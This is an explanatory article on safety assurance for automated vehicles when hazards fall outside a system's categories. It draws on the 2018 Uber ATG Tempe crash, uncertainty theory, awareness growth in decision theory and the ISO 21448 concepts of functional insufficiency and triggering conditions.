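# Safety assurance for hazards a system has no category for

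## Background: the 2018 Tempe crash and the basic terms of safety assurance

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Much of it starts with a list of ways the system could hurt someone. Engineers reduce the risk from each and argue that what remains is acceptable. The list covers only what its writers thought of and had terms to describe. Software that perceives its surroundings and acts on them has a similar limit, because it works with a fixed set of categories. A system can therefore run exactly as designed and still do harm, because something that matters fits neither its categories nor those of its engineers. ISO 21448 is an automotive standard for harm of this general kind, and a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows in unusual detail how such harm can happen.

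### The crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) names her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system was in control, and one human operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

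In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and the car was doing about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The NTSB estimated that full braking at any point in the next 3.5 seconds would have stopped the car short of her. The system tracked her until impact, but it kept changing its label for her and the path it predicted she would take.

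| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, a laser ranging sensor) | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying put and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
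| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then withheld braking for one second, while the car traveled about 60 feet. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

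### The design rules behind the timeline

Every line of that log follows from rules Uber ATG had written into the system. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study from the same investigation, describes these rules. The software sorted each detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" (an unknown object). It then assigned the object a goal based on its class. For example, it gave a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of moving with the traffic in that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to predict where the object would go next.

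Each time the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history. The prediction step then treated Herzberg as a new object, with no past positions to show that she was walking across the road. If the new label held for a moment, the software used the goal for that label and predicted that she would travel up the left lane as a car or a cyclist would. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could extrapolate a crossing from their observed speed, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

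The one-second suppression of braking was also deliberate. The design defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber ATG told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason, so the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to step in. If the car could still avoid a collision within both limits after that second, it braked up to them. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed gently, since the design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact. At the permitted rate of build-up, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, and the software registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

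The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the investigators found no mechanical defect relevant to the crash. Uber ATG's fleet had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times with the system in control.

A fault is a departure from the design, such as a sensor failing or a program violating its specification. A system with no faults can still be unsafe if its specification leaves something out or its technology cannot do the task well enough.

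### The official cause

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, not the system's lack of a category for jaywalkers. It attributed her failure to distraction by her phone, on which she was streaming a television show. She was looking down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

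The NTSB named Uber ATG's management as a contributing cause. It found that the company's risk assessment was inadequate, that its oversight of operators was ineffective, and that it lacked adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention when they monitor a machine that rarely fails. The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan, though the company told Beene and Levin that it did have safety policies and procedures. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras were pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

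Uber ATG had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radars shared frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

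The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability. According to *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for AI-based systems, prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber ATG was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case out of court.

The software's categories still mattered. The operator was there because the company expected the software to have gaps, and the NTSB found that Uber ATG "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of those gaps. After the crash, Uber ATG changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, added crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians, and removed the one-second delay. When it replayed the sensor data through the new version, the software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before that moment. The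 new version also contained other changes, so the replay does not isolate the effect of the added goal.

### Three places where a category can be missing

A represented category is a kind of thing, event or state that a system's model, or its engineers' analysis, can express and act on. In an automated car, a category can be missing from the perception labels, the model used for prediction and planning, or the engineers' analysis of what could go wrong. The Tempe crash involves all three gaps to different degrees.

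The perception labels are the least clear case, because the software did have a class for pedestrians. According to Beene and Levin's headline, the car "Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers". The NTSB supports that reading in one passage of its final report, where it attributes the failure to label Herzberg a pedestrian to her crossing away from a crosswalk. In a later, more careful analysis in the same report, the NTSB wrote that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and it treated the wrong labels as a separate failure. This second account fits the design rules better, because they provide for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The label set had no class for a person on foot pushing a bicycle. That may have contributed to the switching between labels, but the investigators did not establish that it did.

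The software had a label, "other", for objects that fit no other category. The label was appropriate for an object the software could not identify, but it did not help because of the behaviour attached to it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software labelled Herzberg "other" when she was already partly in the car's lane. It assumed that objects with this label stay still, so it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds that plan was useless. A cautious rule for the same label, such as slowing down for any unidentified object near the lane, would have changed the car's response without any improvement in recognition, but it would also have caused more braking for harmless objects.

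Until 1.2 seconds before the crash, every path the software predicted for Herzberg had her either standing still or moving along a lane. Its prediction model did not include walking across the road as a possible path for an object with any of the labels she received.

A later crash shows the same kind of gap, this time mostly in prediction rather than in perception labels. In 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the taxi's software tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, a Nissan, until they collided. It did not predict that the collision would change the position or motion of either. The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, and 1.73 seconds later the pedestrian came off it into the taxi's path. By then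 the software had also lost track of the pedestrian, so perception failed too, but only after a collision that the prediction model could not represent.

An omission does the most damage in the engineers' hazard analysis, because nobody designs a label, a goal or a test for a hazard that nobody has considered. Tempe is a weaker example of this than its reputation suggests, because Uber ATG knew about jaywalkers. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met them, and its training course included jaywalking scenarios and motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians. The software still had no category for jaywalkers, and the company relied on the operator to make up for that. It also had warning about the operators, having caught 18 of them breaking the rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement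 that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". Tempe is therefore an example of a known hazard that had no category in the software. A hazard missing from everybody's analysis is a harder problem, because engineers then have no training syllabus that lists it to check the software against.

### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines the basic terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. For automated vehicles, the hazards of interest are things the vehicle does, such as continuing at speed towards someone in its lane. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

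The guide divides the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In Tempe, exposure depended on how many people walked on that stretch of road. A one-day count in June 2018 found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, probably more than usual because of a concert nearby. The hazardous event was the car's failure to slow for a pedestrian, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm depended on the operator.

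Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have put their safety measures in place. It is never zero, so the guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. For road vehicles, safety is usually defined as the absence of unreasonable risk.

The guide also says that being safe means being protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", and that the public is mistaken to think it means protection from all hazards. This fits poorly with the guide's own definition of safety, which covers intolerable risk from any source. The procedure it recommends is also limited to recognized hazards, because it starts with identifying each hazard, then estimating the risk and reducing it until it is tolerable. A hazard that nobody identified still adds to the real residual risk, but the estimate leaves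 it out.

### Operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to operate. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, lists examples such as geography, environment, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. In Tempe, Uber ATG limited its cars to mapped routes on ordinary roads, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in any weather except heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within those limits. An ODD can keep a system away from conditions that its designers can name, but nobody had excluded roads where people cross between junctions.

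### Safety assurance and the safety case

The NTSB uses "safety assurance" for the part of a company's safety management system that keeps checking whether existing protections work and looks for new sources of risk. Reviewing the footage of operators would have been part of this work. More broadly, the term means the whole effort to justify confidence that a system's risk is acceptably low.

The usual product of that effort is a safety case. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Its elements are requirements, arguments and evidence. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) stresses that test reports are not enough without an argument showing how each document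 contributes to the absence of unreasonable risk.

A safety case for the Tempe tests might have claimed that the car was acceptably safe on this loop because the software handled ordinary traffic and an alert operator handled the rest. That argument would have required evidence that operators stayed alert, and Uber ATG had hardly looked for any.

No rule required the company to write a safety case. Arizona did not ask for a safety application from companies that tested with a person on board, and the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), offered only voluntary guidance, which the NTSB criticised as cursory. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)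 describes the regulation as built around a safety-case approach. The draft had already required manufacturers to submit a valid safety case, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In the United States, the safety case is still a matter for guidance. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, lists it among the topics on which NHTSA is taking comments until July 2027.

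UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN regulation also requires manufacturers to have their safety management systems audited and to keep monitoring their vehicles on the road. Manufacturers must demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. This claim covers all risk from the system, including risk from hazards missing from the manufacturer's list.

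## Ontological uncertainty: when the model lacks the relevant thing

Safety engineers treat the hazards missing from a manufacturer's list as a form of uncertainty. They distinguish between kinds of uncertainty because each takes different work to reduce. For example, more test drives can improve an estimate of how often a detector misses pedestrians, but not an estimate that nobody has thought to make.

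### Three kinds of uncertainty

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) classify uncertainty by its place in a model. A model here can be a set of equations, a diagram of possible failures, or an engineer's mental picture of a system. They illustrate this with a universe that contains only two planets. One model uses Newton's laws, under which the planets' present positions and velocities determine all their later ones. Another is statistical, built by recording the positions many times and calculating how often each planet is in each region of space.

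Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness within a probabilistic model. The statistical model gives the chance of finding a planet in a region, but not the planet's current position, and further observations do not change that. The randomness comes from the choice of model, since Newton's equations describe the same two planets without randomness.

Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that the modeller is aware of. For example, a model that treats each planet as a single point gets the orbits slightly wrong if the planets' mass is unevenly distributed. Newton's laws still hold, and measuring where the mass lies would improve the model. In the statistical model, epistemic uncertainty is the gap between the frequencies observed so far and the true probabilities, which tends to shrink as observations accumulate.

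Ontological uncertainty is "complete ignorance in the model of a relevant aspect of the system". In the example, a third planet that neither model contains pulls the other two off their predicted paths. Repairing either model requires adding the third planet; better measurements of the two known planets are not enough. The definition includes the word "relevant" because every model leaves out almost everything, such as the pull of a speck of dust on the planets. In safety work, an omission is relevant if it can change whether the system hurts someone.

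Some engineers consider only aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and leave out the ontological kind. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. They call even the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty "not crucial", because probability theory can handle both. In a simplified example, three sensors of different types look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. Over 1,000 sample encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the pedestrian in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters.

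That figure covers chance and limited data, but not a shared cause of failure that nobody has listed. If one encounter in 10,000 involved something that defeats all three sensors together, the vote would fail about ten times as often as calculated, and a sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues present independence only as an assumption for a first analysis, but their calculation has no term for such a cause. This is why Gansch and Adee want to treat ontological uncertainty as a separate kind. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, while addressing ontological uncertainty requires studying the system's surroundings more closely and extending the model.

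### Accuracy, correctness and surprise

Gansch and Adee's rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness. For example, a model that treats lumpy planets as point masses is inaccurate, while a model that includes only two of three planets is incorrect. They admit that the boundary is blurred, since in their example the first sign of either problem is a planet slightly out of place. An astronomer who believes there are two planets could adjust their assumed masses until the orbits fit the record, mistaking a missing planet for a measurement problem. The adjusted model would fail only later, when the third planet came closer.

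They also suggest judging by surprise, for which they offer a formal measure, conditional entropy. If S is the state of the real system and M is the model's description of it, the conditional entropy is

H(S|M) = −Σ p(s, m) log₂ p(s|m),

with the sum running over every pair of a real state s and a description m. It is the average amount of information, in bits, that someone who has the model's description still lacks about the real state. It is zero if the description always settles the state, and it rises as more real states fit the same description.

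Calculating conditional entropy requires a list of the real states and their probabilities, and a person who has never thought of a third planet cannot include it. Engineers can therefore use conditional entropy to compare a poor model with a richer one, for instance in hindsight, but not to measure how much their richest model leaves out.

### A detector that knows only cars and pedestrians

Gansch and Adee apply the three kinds of uncertainty to a camera whose software sorts objects into cars and pedestrians. The engineers suspect that the road also holds other things, so they add a state called "unknown" to their own analysis. The analysis is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which a table of probabilities describes each link. The table below gives the chance of each result for each actual object.

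| Actual object | Share of encounters | "Car" | "Pedestrian" | One of the two | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Unknown | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The table includes all three kinds of uncertainty. The shares of encounters represent aleatory uncertainty. The column "one of the two" represents epistemic uncertainty. The engineers use it for cases where they cannot say which of the two labels the software would choose, and the software never outputs it. The "unknown" row represents ontological uncertainty.

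Suppose the software reports "none". Bayes' rule gives the probability that the object is of an unknown kind:

P(unknown | none) = (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.07 / 0.1105 ≈ 0.63.

Unknown objects therefore account for about 63% of the cases in which the software reports nothing, though they make up only a tenth of encounters. The printed row for unknown objects adds up to 0.9 instead of 1, evidently by mistake. This hardly affects the result, since rescaling the row to 1 raises the 0.7 to 0.78 and the 63% to about 66%.

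Two other features of the example matter more. The network has no state for an empty road, so the 63% applies only when something is in front of the camera. On a real road, "none" is usually correct. The result also depends heavily on the 0.1 assumed for unknown objects. If they made up 1% of encounters, with cars and pedestrians sharing the rest, the answer would fall to about 14%, and at 0.1% it would fall to about 1.5%. Gansch and Adee do not say where the 0.1 comes from, which is fine for an illustration, but an engineer using the method on a real car would need a source for the figure.

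### Does a probability turn the unknown into something known?

One objection to this example is that once "unknown" is a state in the network with a probability of 0.1, the engineers are aware of it and unsure only of how likely it is. By Gansch and Adee's own definitions, that is epistemic uncertainty, so ontological uncertainty would disappear as soon as anybody wrote it down.

Part of the answer is that the example contains two models, the engineers' analysis and the camera's software. Whatever the engineers write in their analysis, the software has no category for the object, and the gap in its model remains ontological until somebody changes the software.

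The engineers' analysis is the harder case. Their uncertainty about the number 0.1 is epistemic, but the state "unknown" shows only that the model is incomplete, not what is missing. An engineer can use the state "pedestrian" to derive a range of speeds, likely paths, the injury a collision would cause, and a test with a dummy, but can derive none of these from "unknown". Even the 0.7 is doubtful, because it describes how the camera responds to things nobody has specified. A test with odd objects could supply a figure, but only for the objects the testers thought to include.

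Filling in such a state requires discovering what belongs in it. In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) modelled why a laser-based detector misses vehicles. The initial model used expert knowledge and included factors such as weather, reflections and whether something hid the vehicle. Adee then tested the misses statistically for further causes and, as a result, added traffic density to the model, where its effect could be estimated like that of any other factor. The objection is therefore right that naming a gap changes the kind of uncertainty involved, but the name has to be more specific than "something else".

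### Unawareness in decision theory

Philosophers and economists have worked on the same problem for longer, under the name of unawareness. In standard Bayesian theory, a rational person spreads degrees of belief, or credences, over a fixed set of possibilities. When the person learns that E is true, their credence in A becomes P(A and E) / P(E). This rule redistributes probability among the existing possibilities, but it cannot add a new one or raise a credence that starts at zero. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adopts a description of unawareness as a "lack of conception" rather than a lack of information.

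One remedy is to include "none of the above" in the list of possibilities from the start. Philosophers call this entry the catch-all hypothesis. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* traces the term to Shimony in 1970. The engineers' "unknown" object is a catch-all. A discovery then splits the catch-all into the newly named possibility and a smaller remainder, and the ordinary rules of probability still apply.

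The usual complaint about the catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", is that there is no principled way to assign it a probability. Evidence supports a theory to the extent that the theory predicted it, and the catch-all makes no specific predictions. Physicists in the 1890s could compare two classical theories by how well they fit experiments, but they could not assess a theory that nobody had written yet in this way. The philosophers of science Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest giving the catch-all an indefinite credence or none at all.

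In reply, de Canson argues that people can know a lot about a possibility without knowing its content. Someone given a wrapped book by a friend who loves experimental literature can be fairly confident that it is neither a novel nor poetry, yet have no idea what else it might be. A physicist who knows how many successful theories later failed has grounds to expect the current ones to fail too. A record of past surprises can therefore support a probability for the next one. I find no flaw in the examples, but both rely on a record or habit that carries over to the new case.

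In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) worry instead that "everything else" makes sense only against a complete set of possibilities, which a person with limited awareness cannot access. They also call it "not obviously true" that rationality requires everyone to keep a catch-all, and want a model that leaves that question open. They prefer to let the list of possibilities change, and distinguish two ways it can grow. Expansion adds a possibility that competes with the old ones, as when someone who expected a thriller or a comedy at the cinema realises that the film could be a drama. Refinement splits the old possibilities by a new property, such as whether the film's French is easy or difficult.

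How should the old credences change when the list grows? Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the new possibility takes its probability proportionally from the old ones, so that the ratios between them stay the same. For two old possibilities A and B that exclude each other,

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B),

where P⁺ is the credence after the discovery. Suppose the camera's engineers had at first thought only of cars and pedestrians, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If they then discover a third kind of object and give it 0.1, the rule yields 0.6 for cars and 0.3 for pedestrians. If they give it 0.01, it yields 0.66 and 0.33. The rule fixes the ratio of two to one and leaves the size of the newcomer open. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this in a later version of their paper, which Chakravarty and colleagues quote: the theory "does not predict the probability of the new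 events". Chakravarty and colleagues can calculate the remaining probabilities by assuming that different actions have independent outcomes, but they too need the probability of the new event as an input.

Steele and Stefánsson dispute even the ratios, arguing that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. When physicists became aware of special relativity, they had reason to change their relative confidence in two older ideas: that the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, and that it does not. In a more everyday example, someone sees their partner enter a best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then mentions that the two might be planning a surprise party. An affair now looks less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although the person was already aware of both possibilities.

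Refinement can have the same effect. The filmgoer who realises that the language could be easy or difficult may recall that the cinema's owner has simple tastes, and that thrillers tend to use simple language. A thriller then becomes more likely relative to a comedy. A defender of the ratio rule could argue that in each case awareness grows first and the ratios change in a second step. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because no new evidence prompts the second step.

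Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives a simpler counterexample. Someone believes that the tails side of a fair coin always shows a lion, so they give heads and lion a probability of 0.5 each. They then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead of the lion. Heads should stay at 0.5, and only the lion should lose probability. Preserving the ratio of heads to lion would make tails more likely than heads, even though the coin is fair. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds that one must work out how the new possibility relates to the old ones before applying a rule for the credences.

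### A number for hazards nobody has conceived

Somebody has to choose the probability of an unconceived hazard, and these rules only constrain how it must fit with the other probabilities. Leaving out the catch-all amounts to choosing zero for the unlisted risk.

Unlisted hazards can cause more harm than listed ones. For example, suppose the listed hazards cause one harmful event in 10 million hours of driving, while an unlisted hazardous situation arises once in 100,000 hours and one in ten of these ends in harm. The unlisted hazards then cause one harmful event per million hours, ten times as many as the listed ones. This estimate depends on how often unlisted hazardous situations arise and how often they end in harm, neither of which can be found from the hazard list.

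De Canson's argument suggests that engineers can estimate the frequency by counting how often their past lists turned out to be incomplete. Statistical estimates of unseen mass, the total probability of kinds not yet observed, make this idea precise. The count helps only if the future resembles the period it covers. Harm is harder to estimate, because a record of mild surprises is weak evidence that the next one will be mild.

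Discovering a hazard also affects the probabilities already in the analysis. If engineers find that some objects they had been counting as pedestrians are a separate kind, the new kind's probability should come from the pedestrian probability alone, not from every category in proportion. The discovery may also cast doubt on all the original probabilities. Schipper (2025) shows that a person with even slight doubts about their original credences may reasonably drop them when they become aware of something new, rather than keep their ratios fixed.

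A numerical estimate for unconceived hazards can therefore be reasonable, provided that its source is given and someone keeps checking it. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion from engineering in *What's Really Different with AI?*. They hold that uncertainty about the open world can never be eliminated, and that manufacturers must therefore monitor vehicles in use and revise the risk estimate when an assumption fails.

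### Problems that look similar

A rare event is not an ontological gap if engineers can describe it. An event with a probability of one in a billion is still in the model, unlike the third planet. Werling and colleagues class the sudden appearance of a pedestrian in the lane as aleatory. Even if this seldom happens on a motorway, engineers can estimate its frequency and stage it on a test track.

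A distribution shift within known categories changes how often known things occur or how they look. Near a stadium, pedestrians might make up 60% of encounters and cars 30%, so the old figures would be wrong, but new counts would correct them. Likewise, a detector that misses people in carnival costumes needs better examples of a category it already has. Electric scooters are a harder case. The software might label a rider "pedestrian", which is defensible, but then predict a walking pace because its prediction model has no pedestrian who travels at 15 mph. As with the label "other" at Tempe, the problem is the behaviour the software attaches to the label.

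In a misclassification, the right category exists but the software picks another, as when the camera calls a pedestrian a car, which has a 0.005 chance of happening. The Tempe software made this kind of mistake with its labels, but its predictions lacked the right category. The two problems can't be told apart from output logs alone, because an unknown object labelled "car" and a pedestrian labelled "car" leave the same entry. Somebody has to look at the object and check whether the system had a correct category for it.

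The hardest case is a missing link between familiar things. Karni and Vierø describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about water, mosquitoes and the fever, but not how they were connected. Karni and Vierø treat discovering such a link as a change in what people believe possible, and reserve "growing awareness" for new actions and new outcomes. Under Gansch and Adee's definition, the uncertainty is ontological if the doctors' model lacked the link. If the doctors had considered the link and ruled it out, their model would have contained it with probability zero. In either case, a hazard analysis would have approved the bowls.

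## Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions in ISO 21448

The bowls of water in Panama worked as intended and were still a hazard. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, has no procedure for such a case because it covers only faults. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448:2022) explains that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals only with deviations from it. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 can show that a car does what its specification requires, but not that the specification is safe.

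### Functional insufficiencies

The assumption is reasonable for an airbag, which engineers know how to specify and test. It is weaker for a car that relies on cameras, radar and software to interpret its surroundings, because nobody can list every situation the car will meet. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addressed this problem first in a preliminary specification, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), which dealt mainly with emergency braking and driver assistance. The 2022 standard covers every level of driving automation and adds a clause on vehicles already in use. Both exclude cyberattacks, deliberate abuse of the system, and direct harm from the technology, such as eye damage from a lidar beam.

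In its summary of the 2022 standard, ISO divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds:

- An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in the requirements, either for the whole vehicle or for one of its components. A system that meets such requirements can still behave hazardously.
- A performance insufficiency is a technical limit in a component, such as a camera that cannot see through glare.

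In an example from 2019, a detector correctly identifies a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then rejects the detection because the speed is implausible for a pedestrian. The rule about plausible speeds makes no allowance for skateboards, and this small gap in the requirements is an insufficiency of specification. As a safeguard, ISO proposes a second braking system with its own sensing and processing, which helps as long as its designers did not write the same rule into it. Some towns paint an optical illusion of a running child on the road to alert drivers. A camera system can mistake the painting for a real child, which is, by contrast, a performance insufficiency.

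ISO acknowledges that all these insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, meaning mistakes built into every copy of a product. It treats them separately because they need different remedies. ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 can both apply to the same component. For example, engineers may cap the force of automatic braking so that a false alarm does less damage. ISO 21448 covers needless braking within the cap, while ISO 26262 covers a defect that lets the brakes exceed it.

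### From triggering condition to harm

A functional insufficiency can stay hidden for years, until a triggering condition occurs. This is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The 2019 specification contains an example, an emergency braking system that relies on radar, in which the whole chain is visible:

1. A drinks can on the road returns a radar echo (triggering condition).
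2. The software cannot tell this echo from that of a real obstacle (functional insufficiency).
3. The car brakes hard for no reason (hazardous behaviour).
4. Another car is following (hazardous event, the combination of the behaviour with a situation in which it can hurt someone).
5. The driver behind cannot stop in time, and the collision injures people (harm).

Engineers can break the chain at several points. In the example, they limit the strength or duration of the braking, which makes the collision less severe. They then eliminate every known false alarm except the one from a moving drinks can, which they accept on the assumption that cans seldom roll in front of cars. A known hazard can therefore remain in a finished product, justified by an estimate of how often it occurs.

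Foreseeable misuse can enter the chain in three places. A driver may switch on a motorway system in a town, where the system misses a red light. A driver may believe the system is on when it is off. A driver who is supposed to supervise the system may not be watching when they need to intervene.

At Tempe, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. It activated insufficiencies of specification (labels without a crossing goal, the deleted tracking history and the one-second delay) and a performance insufficiency (the unstable labels), so the car kept its speed as it approached the person in its lane. The operator's inattention, a foreseeable misuse, removed the last chance to control the event.

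### Four areas of scenarios

ISO sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system would behave hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to move scenarios from area 3 to area 2 by discovering them, and from area 2 to area 1 by improving the system or restricting its use. This work does not involve area 4. A scenario's classification depends on what the developer knows as well as what happens on the road. Uber ATG knew about jaywalkers, so for that company they belonged in area 2.

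ISO suggests picturing the size of each area as the share of scenarios that fall in it. This helps readers follow the process but misleads them about risk. One common and deadly scenario can outweigh a thousand rare and mild ones, so an area can shrink a great deal while most of its risk remains. The 2019 text also sets two different goals for unknown hazardous scenarios. Developers should argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they should reduce the area as far as possible "with an acceptable level of effort". A company can reach the limit of reasonable effort well before the risk is acceptable.

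### The work, clause by clause

The table below uses the clause structure of 2022, with details of clauses 5 to 12 from the 2019 text.

| Clause | Task | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specification and design | A description of the functions, sensors and algorithms, with their known limits and countermeasures |
| 6 | Hazards | A list of hazardous events, their severity and controllability, and acceptance criteria for the residual risk |
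| 7 | Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions | A list of both, with a judgement on whether the system's response to each condition is acceptable |
| 8 | Modifications | Design changes, restrictions on use, handovers to the driver and measures against misuse |
| 9 | Test strategy | A plan of analyses, simulations and drives, with reasons why they suffice |
| 10 | Known scenarios | Test results and an evaluation of the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios |
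| 11 | Unknown scenarios | Test results and an evaluation of the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios |
| 12 | Overall evaluation | A recommendation to accept, conditionally accept or reject the release |
| 13 | Operation | A process for monitoring vehicles in use and resolving the problems it reveals |

Engineers do not work through the clauses strictly in order. If they find a new limitation in clause 7 or a test fails in clause 10, they go back to change the design and update its description. Clause 6 covers only what the car might do and how bad the result would be, not the causes, which are covered in clause 7.

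Besides a low average probability, clause 7 requires that no scenario produce the hazard systematically, as would happen if a particular structure made the car brake excessively every time. The risk from one such structure might be tiny when averaged over a whole fleet, but a commuter who passes it twice a day would face the hazard each time.

In the 2019 version, only the objectives of each clause are binding. A company can choose its own methods and claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it has achieved them. Two companies can therefore comply with analyses of very different depth, depending largely on how well each searches for triggering conditions.

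### How engineers find triggering conditions

ISO recommends that engineers both start from a known weakness and look for scenarios that would expose it, and start from conditions on the road and look for weaknesses.

The simplest aid is a list experts compiled from earlier projects. For sensors, it includes weather, glare, interference from other vehicles and poor reflection. Some entries are hard to guess without experience, such as the effect of a heavy woollen coat on ultrasonic sensors. For the software that plans the car's movements, the list includes road layout, the behaviour of other drivers, construction sites and wrong-way driving.

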